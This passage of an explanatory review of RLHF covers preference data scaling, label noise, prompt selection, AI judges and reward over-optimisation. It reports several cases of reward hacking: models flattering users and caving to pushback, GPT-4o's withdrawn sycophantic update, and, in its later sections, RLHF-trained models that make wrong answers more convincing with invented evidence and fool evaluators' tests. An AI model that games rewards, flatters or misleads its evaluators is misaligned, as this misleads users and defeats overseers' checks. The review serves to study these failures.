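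Annotators' time matters because careful judgements take longer than quick ones. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks and had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average rose to 71.4. When they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, it reached 72.1. When they could also use search engines and AI assistants, and had to check facts and have code run, it reached 74.2.

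Preference data is expensive to collect. Lambert describes a six-week data contract with weekly deliveries, costing about $500,000, as small. He expects developers to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones because of quality problems.

### What more comparisons buy

Each doubling of the preference data generally helps by a similar or slightly smaller amount, so each further gain of the same size takes more data than the last. Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

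Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured something closer to what developers want, which is how much better the chosen answers get. Their argument starts from a simple model in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers and contains no information about any others. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than pick the best of those $2M$, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. The limit on the average gain is

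$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a new prompt and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. If $K$ is large and $p$ is 1, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. If $K$ is the smaller of the two terms, more data doesn't raise the limit at all, because the policy may not move far enough to use it.

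To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices and had them pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, the last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons, adds about three quarters as much as the first, from 600 to 1,200. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

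Each prompt in this experiment had 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The curve therefore shows the value of adding prompts but not whether 300 pairs per prompt is too many. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human judges or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The amount needed also depends on how complicated the preference is. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, studied a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of an answer. With $n$ comparisons, the best achievable estimation error is proportional to $d/n$. If only $k$ of the features matter, it is proportional to $k\log(d/k)/n$, even if it isn't known which ones. With 4,096 features of which 20 matter, the second case requires about 40 times less data, ignoring constants. A real reward model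 also learns its features, so the formula is only a guide, but it fits Ziegler and colleagues' experience that changing a text's style took far fewer comparisons than summarising.

Some preferences may not get easier to predict with more data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the better one. As the data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with a definite right answer, and there was no clear trend on tests of subjective preference. The researchers suggest this is partly because style came to affect their models' scores less, while some of those tests reward longer or richer answers. A model also can't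 learn what a different group of judges likes from more votes by one community.

### What wrong labels do to the curve

Suppose 90% of labellers prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a score difference of $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A wins only 66% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1$), and the score difference shrinks to about 0.66. A still scores higher, so with enough data, the reward model's accuracy would not change.

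A smaller lead is easier to miss when data is limited. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong at random, detecting the same preference takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is about 6 times as many at a 30% error rate, and at 50% no amount of data is enough. InstructGPT's agreement figures would imply an error rate of 16% if all disagreement were random mistakes, which would require about 2.2 times as many labels.

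Experiments support this. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The gain still grew with the square root of $\log M$, though the fit was looser. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average score on RewardBench fell only from 84% to 76% when half of its training labels were arbitrary, though fewer than half were wrong because some arbitrary labels are right by chance.

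This robustness means that accuracy, the usual check, can miss a serious problem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's data and trained two reward models on it. Swapping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score difference between better and worse answers fell faster, halving at 16% swapped labels in the smaller model and at 33% in the larger. With half the labels swapped, using the reward model to choose among 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet its scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

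Errors also do more damage when they fall on close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. People are more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so random swaps may understate the harm of real errors. Reversing every close pair probably overstates it, because an unsure labeller is closer to guessing than to choosing the worse answer every time.

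The share of preference labels that are wrong in practice is hard to establish. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) describes flipping the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a model disagreed with. A policy trained by DPO on the flipped data beat the supervised model 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. This suggests that many of the flipped labels were wrong, but it is not conclusive, because relabelling data to match one model's view also makes the data more consistent and so easier to learn from, even where the original label reflected a legitimate difference in taste.

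### Better sources and better checking

Where comparisons come from can matter more than how many there are. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three websites. It scored 84% on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77% on Reddit and 69% on Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83%, so the model learned something about good answers in general from votes on maths answers. Using forum votes as labels costs a developer almost nothing, and they were most useful as preparation for training on a smaller set of human comparisons.

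Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting data did not improve the reward model. When they filtered the pairs first, performance kept rising as they added more. It improved slightly further when they reversed the labels of rejected pairs and added those too. In an early version of the project, about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. At least for benchmark scores, most of the 26 million pairs brought comparatively modest further gains.

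### Choosing prompts for reinforcement learning

Adding prompts to reinforcement learning requires no labels, but it doesn't always improve the model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this at ByteDance in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to the one million they already had. The new prompts covered maths, coding, instruction following and creative writing. Training on all six million gave no improvement over the original million. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

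To find out why, the researchers looked at the rewards on the new prompts. For coding and some other reasoning tasks, a program checked the answer. For the rest, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with a reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The reference was a known correct answer where one existed. Otherwise, it was the best of several answers from the supervised model, chosen by an ordinary reward model.

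About 90% of the new prompts received scores above 0.5, which should indicate that the policy's answers were better than the references. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the references and contained patterns that raised the reward model's score without improving the answer. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

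Their selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the new prompts with the *lowest* scores. It works as follows:

1. Score the policy's answers to the new prompts with the reward model.
2. Adjust the scores within each subject, because maths and creative writing have different typical scores.
3. Keep the lowest-scoring 10%, about 500,000 prompts.
4. Add them to the original million and run PPO again from the start.

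With a model of about 25 billion parameters, the selected prompts made no difference for the first 2,000 steps. After that, the original dataset produced no further gains, while the new mixture kept improving the model until about step 4,000. Pre-PPO, using prompts chosen with the smaller model, raised the overall score of a model of about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1 on a harder test set. The researchers also tried training on coding prompts first, then adding maths, and later everything else. Combining this ordering with Pre-PPO raised the larger model's score from human evaluators from 64.4 to 67.6.

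When the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, performance got noticeably worse. They conclude that good prompts are scarce and that collecting more prompts does not necessarily help.

The experiment changed quantity and quality together, so its result doesn't show that quantity is useless. Pre-PPO ranks prompts by score, so going from 10% to 50% added higher-scoring prompts, which are the most open to exploitation. It also raised the share of new prompts from about a third to about 70%. To test quantity alone, the researchers would need to compare random samples of different sizes from the lowest-scoring 10%, and they do not report doing so.

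Another of their experiments suggests that the method discards some useful prompts. Restoring maths and logic prompts that Pre-PPO had excluded improved performance slightly. Scores on tasks checked by a program also kept rising throughout training, while scores on tasks without a known correct answer peaked after about 2,100 steps. So "good prompts are scarce" seems the better reading, though whether a prompt is good depends on the reward. For example, a request for a poem may be useless with a reward model that overvalues flowery language but valuable with one that doesn't.

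Shen and colleagues offer a further explanation, based on their finding that the reward model responded mainly to large differences between answers in creative tasks. They suspect that learning these differences first makes it harder for the policy to learn subtle ones later. They measured differences by how many edits would turn one answer into the other, which they acknowledge is crude.

*Rufus-Air*, Amazon's training recipe, is a second example of prompts doing harm. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged the model's other skills, especially coding and instruction following, though the developers give no figures. They then removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise broken answers, about a third of the total. After training on the rest, the model's win rate on a creative writing test rose from 39% to 53%, and its scores on the maths and instruction-following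 tests monitored during this run changed by at most 1.3 points.

It is slightly puzzling that this filter helped, since it checked the dataset's answers and training used only the prompts. Perhaps broken answers tend to come with broken conversations. The more varied prompts from HelpSteer3 were not a solution either. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The developers say this happened because the reward model could not reliably judge answers to such complex requests, which is close to what Shen and colleagues found.

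### Why fresh comparisons are worth more

Comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained or a similar one. Suppose an early policy gives vague or wrong answers to tax questions, and labellers' comparisons train the reward model to tell the two apart. After some training, the policy's answers are all clear and correct, and the best ones also mention the filing deadline. The old comparisons contain nothing about deadlines, so the reward model cannot reliably tell which of the new answers are better. A few comparisons of the new answers would fix this, but thousands more between vague and wrong answers would not.

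Bai and colleagues did this by updating the reward model and the policy about once a week and having crowdworkers talk to the new version. This added many more high-quality answers to the data, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. A comparison using the same amount of data showed that the benefit did not come simply from having more of it. Meta collected its preference data for Llama 2 in 14 batches for similar reasons.

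Lambert considers fresh comparisons important but says the need for them is not well documented. They are also awkward to obtain, because data companies schedule their workers weeks ahead and a developer must have a model ready when the labellers are. Comparisons that arrive before the developer can use them become outdated. Written demonstrations don't become outdated in this way, because the model imitates them whatever its own answers look like.

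Old comparisons still have some value. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on answers from many other models, and these reward models scored well on benchmarks. But the benchmarks also consist of other models' answers, so the scores don't measure what fresh data would have added. In *Rufus-Air*, one of these reward models improved the writing of a policy it had not been built for, which is better evidence. A developer can reasonably start with old data to teach the reward model general standards, and pay for new comparisons where the current policy's answers are hard to judge.

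### Using AI models as judges

In the simplest form of AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller. It reads a prompt and two answers and selects the better one. This mainly saves time and money. An AI judge can label the newest policy's answers overnight, without a contract or a six-week schedule, which makes fresh comparisons much easier to get. Lambert says many new teams skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

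AI judges may also need little training data. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes a rubric (a list of criteria for the particular prompt), and a second model uses it to judge the answers. The judge improved as its training data grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, but more data, up to 20,000 examples, didn't improve it further. The developers think the rubric makes the judge's task much easier.

A reward model trained on an AI judge's labels also learns the judge's mistakes. If 40 people label a dataset, some of their individual errors cancel out. If one AI model that tends to prefer confident answers labels it, that preference affects the whole dataset, and adding a million more of its labels only reinforces the preference in the reward model. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this by combining the votes of several AI models, which removes biases specific to one model but not those they all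 share.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, filtering new pairs with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering with human annotators, who could consult AI assistants but made the final decision themselves, improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled added 0.9 points over AI filtering alone. In this way, a modest amount of human work could guide the selection of 26 million pairs. The judges were models available by 2025, and stronger ones may narrow the gap between AI and human filtering.

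AI judgements can also depend on irrelevant context. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When he pressured the models to change their choice, most changed it over 90% of the time. In a similar test, people failed to notice 91% of the time that a web page had swapped their choice, and some went on to justify an answer they had rejected. Labelling does not normally involve such manipulation, so these results measure how firmly judges hold their preferences more than how often their first choice is wrong.

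Automated labelling can also spread an ordinary software error through a whole dataset. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI ratings, had a scoring bug. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

Human and AI feedback are now hard to separate. *Rufus-Air* trained its reward model on labels that came mostly from AI judges. Those judges followed examples labelled by people, who had used AI tools. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data used for the leading commercial models is unknown. As of 2026, he also knows of no open model whose developers have released all of their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

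## How training exploits errors in the reward model

Even a reward model trained on carefully checked comparisons makes mistakes. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring answers, including those the reward model has scored too highly. The reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its comparisons, so as training moves the policy away from such answers, mistakes can account for a growing share of the highest scores. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score rises without an improvement in quality.

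### A reward model that slightly overvalues length

Suppose labellers compare answers to cooking questions, and every answer is between 50 and 150 words long. In this range, longer answers are better because they leave out fewer steps. Past 200 words, extra text is padding and makes an answer worse. Let the true value of an answer $n$ hundred words long be $2n - n^2/2$ points. The reward model has learned only that longer answers are better, and it gives this answer a score of $n + 0.375$.

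| Length in words | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

For answers between 50 and 150 words, the reward model's score is off by at most 0.125 points and ranks every pair correctly, so held-out comparisons would reveal no problem. At first, the policy's answers improve as they get longer. Beyond 200 words they get worse, but the score keeps rising at the same rate. The reward model predicts that a labeller would choose the 400-word answer over the 200-word one 88% of the time, when the true figure is 12%.

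An error can do damage even if it affects only answers that the starting model rarely writes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which the starting model writes 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The rare answer is the worst of the three but has the highest reward. Reward and quality are still correlated on the starting model's output because that answer is so rare. But with InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02, a reward lead of only 0.1 points would make the ideal policy give the worst answer at least 75% of the time.

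### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers need reliable judgements of the policy's answers throughout training to see when quality starts to fall, and collecting these from people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

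They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point,

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

With PPO, this distance grows during training. With best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 6 when choosing among 1,000 answers and about 10 when choosing among 60,000.

The proxy score kept rising with distance, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

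$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and can depend on the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ makes the gain faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it end sooner. Under these formulas, best-of-N peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting quality at twice that distance. PPO peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

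Gao and colleagues connect the two constants with different kinds of error. When errors are random, choosing the highest score favours answers whose error happens to be positive, so part of any gain in score is luck. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and error has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Random errors make the gain in quality smaller, which lowers $\alpha$, but they cannot make quality fall. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from familiar answers, like the one in the cooking example. The researchers think these errors are mostly responsible for $\beta$.

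Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher and further from the start. More comparisons also raised the gold score and narrowed its gap to the proxy score, though the researchers found no simple formula for these effects. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four epochs instead of one didn't change the gold score, but training for one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

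A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold scores.

The KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL distance, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. In a run of fixed length, a penalty can still keep the policy from passing the peak in gold score, even if stopping at the right moment would have worked just as well. This may explain why people rated InstructGPT policies trained without a penalty poorly.

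The experiment measures only how the proxy's judgements differ from the gold model's. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it does not cover cases where labellers themselves choose an answer that only looks right.

### What later work confirms and revises

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that, like DPO, train the policy directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The PPO formula fitted GPT-4's judgments well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form used for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The general shape of the curve is therefore better established than the exact formula.

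Training also exploits errors in the reward when the reward comes from rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy's gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and was lower by step 600, while its proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The effect of a reward model's errors depends on whether they favour the answers that optimisation makes more common, so not every flawed reward model produces this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so choosing the best of more answers cannot make the average result worse. The article also cites a 2025 analysis of best-of-N and similar methods, in which quality could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from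 the start, or fall and then recover.

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues concluded that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less forgoes some of the available improvement, and allowing more risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the KL limit by about 2.3. For best-of-N, the number of candidate answers could grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule covers only how to change the limit as data grows, so a developer still has to find a good starting value by experiment.

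### Reward shift

*Reward shift* is the mismatch between the data used to train the reward model and the answers the policy now writes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved an upper limit on the gap between the result a developer measures (the average reward minus the KL penalty) and the result under people's true preferences. The limit is the sum of three errors:

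- The *sampling error* arises because the developer measures the policy on a limited number of prompts and answers. Writing more answers to the same prompts cannot make up for having too few prompts.
- The *reward shift error* is at most the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data.
- The *KL clipping error* arises because programs estimate the KL penalty from individual answers and often cap extreme values. A low cap makes the estimate less noisy but changes what the training is optimising, and collecting more data doesn't correct this.

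The multiplying factor in the reward shift error is

$$C = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\theta \,\|\, D_{\mathrm{train}})}$$

where $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and answers the policy now produces and $D_{\mathrm{train}}$ the distribution the reward model learned from. $C^2$ is the average, over the policy's current output, of how many times more common each answer has become. Suppose numbered lists made up 1% of the answers in the comparisons and now make up half of the policy's answers. They are 50 times as common as before, and $C$ is about 5. If the reward model's typical error was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, its average error on the new answers could reach 0.5. This happens if the reward model was right about everything except numbered lists, which it scored a full point too high.

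If the policy writes answers that could never have appeared in the comparisons, the factor is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The theorem bounds the worst case, so real errors may be much smaller. Prompts and answers can each shift away from the comparison data, and the factor is at most the product of one term for each. A reward model can therefore fail on a new kind of prompt even if the policy has hardly changed.

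Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable and sometimes made training collapse. The developers therefore used only prompts from the reward model's preference data. They also removed maths and competitive programming prompts, because a program can check those answers more reliably than the reward model can. In an early experiment that kept the maths prompts, the policy's score on AIME25, a 2025 maths competition, dropped by 2%.

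Larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, training stayed stable for only 350 steps, even with a small KL penalty. The developers extended the stable period to 550 steps by changing how they averaged the loss over tokens, and to 950 by also squeezing the rewards into the range from −1 to 1, so that no single mistaken score could dominate an update. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without these measures, and the results were about as good or slightly better. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25.

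### Stopping, relabelling and combining reward models

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, but the developer has to know when to stop. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, stopping at step 240 would have kept the best policy, but the proxy score was still rising at that point. Finding the best stopping point requires a check independent of the proxy score, such as having people read samples of the current policy's answers. Early stopping also only limits the damage, since it can't produce a better policy than the best one reached while training against that reward model.

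New comparisons of the current policy's answers can raise the peak itself. Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one, the gains add up to

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows with the logarithm of $k$, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study of repeated RLHF with a similar result. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

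Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest score as the reward. An answer then gets a high reward only if all the models score it highly, so one model's mistakenly high score isn't enough. In experiments with a gold reward model, such ensembles reduced over-optimisation and improved the policy, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. An ensemble can take less compute than a larger reward model, which needs a larger pretrained model to start from. But like a panel of AI judges, an ensemble doesn't correct mistakes that all its members share.

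### Longer answers

Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training commonly over-optimises for it. Gao and colleagues mention seeing policies in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each word can fail to correct a reward model's bias toward long answers. In the cooking example, the reward model adds one point per hundred words. If the penalty is less than one point per hundred words, the longest answer still scores highest, and if it is more, the shortest does. No fixed penalty makes 200 words the best length, because the reward model's score keeps rising at the same rate after extra words stop adding value.

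In the 2024 experiments on direct training, correcting for length changed how much the answers improved at a given KL divergence, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models held closer to their starting point. The correction may have pushed training towards other errors.

A better reward model seems to help more. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, policies trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The paper also reports scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests that can adjust for style, including length. With the smaller reward model, compressing the rewards and training for longer raised the ordinary score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the adjusted score from 46.6 to 45.8, so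 at least some of the apparent improvement was probably style.

RLHF doesn't always make answers longer. The final *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe made them less wordy and repetitive, partly because the reward model gave low scores to answers cut off at the length limit.

### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

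The researchers then looked for a cause in Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers using 23 features, such as being truthful or matching the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The data also favoured truthful answers.

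Optimisation can amplify a small bias like this, but the measured effects were mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly tailored its feedback to users' opinions and repeated their mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. But using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced agreement with users' wrong beliefs.

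More recent work also weakens the claim that training on people's preferences simply makes models flatter users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where it was appropriate to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most earlier evidence is observational and often cannot separate the effects of the reward and the training algorithm.

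Flattery can still pass a developer's checks because users like it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after it became what *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) calls "excessively flattering to the point of unreliability". The withdrawal alone does not show which part of the training caused the flattery.

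One remedy that needs no new labels is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Answers selected using the modified input were consistently less sycophantic than those selected using the original.

In a harder test, the researchers told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and had Claude 2's reward model choose the best of 4,096 answers. For the most difficult misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, so more labels of the same kind might not fix the reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes changing the training instead, so that the policy cannot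 agree with users more than it did before RLHF but otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

### Answers that persuade without being right

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing, which is harder to notice than the failures above, where a careful reader can often see that something is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two kinds of task with known correct answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for judging correctly.

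For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
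|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often, but it was hardly more correct. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they show that its wrong answers became more convincing. After training, its invented evidence was more believable and its arguments contradicted themselves less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become careless.

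The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But hurried judgements are also common in practice, and Wen and colleagues note that crowdworkers may spend only a minute on their feedback. The experiment used small models and two tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

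Several remedies for over-optimisation would do little here. New comparisons from the same evaluators would contain the same misjudgements, and every reward model in an ensemble trained on them would learn those misjudgements. Stopping when approval peaks would not help, because approval is the misleading measure. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads the network's internal state. It had spotted faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models.

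Training instead on a reward based on the correct answers made the models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This is a good reason to use programs to judge answers wherever they can check them. For other tasks, the evaluators need more time or better tools. Letting annotators search the web and run code greatly improved Liu and colleagues' reward models, but the improvement was measured on benchmarks, not on answers that a policy had learned to make convincing. Wen and colleagues point out that most methods for assisting evaluators have not been tested on such answers.

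## What carries over to new instructions and tasks

No training set includes every request users will make, so an assistant has to handle kinds of instruction that were rare or absent in its training. The tests with held-out labellers don't measure this ability, because they only check whether a model's answers suit other people.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, although both made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. One example prompt contains a short program for calculating binomial coefficients and a question about the purpose of the list C. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer. InstructGPT's answer, that the list stores the coefficients as the program runs, was nearly right. GPT-3 did answer this question about half the time, so the improvement was partly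 in reliability.

Other behaviour carried over less well. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect this happened because few training prompts contained false premises. They give no cause for the English replies, though the training data were almost entirely in English. The model also did worse when an instruction set several conditions at once, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

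This evidence is qualitative. The researchers did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded on rare kinds of prompt, and they picked the example prompts to illustrate particular behaviours. The examples also compare GPT-3 with the finished model, so they can't show whether the demonstrations or the reinforcement learning caused the difference. Since GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, the tendency to treat a prompt as a request probably carried over, more than any new skill with code or French.

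### Comparing the training stages on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested the stages separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared three ways of using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model: supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF with PPO starting from the supervised model, and best-of-N sampling (N = 16) from the supervised model.

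For summarising, they trained on the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project, then tested the models on new Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they used models from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project whose training instructions came from a language model. The in-distribution test used new instructions generated in the same way. One out-of-distribution test, AlpacaEval, collects instructions from several public datasets. The other, Sequential Instructions, contains requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

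| Test | Ranking, best first | Drop from the in-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
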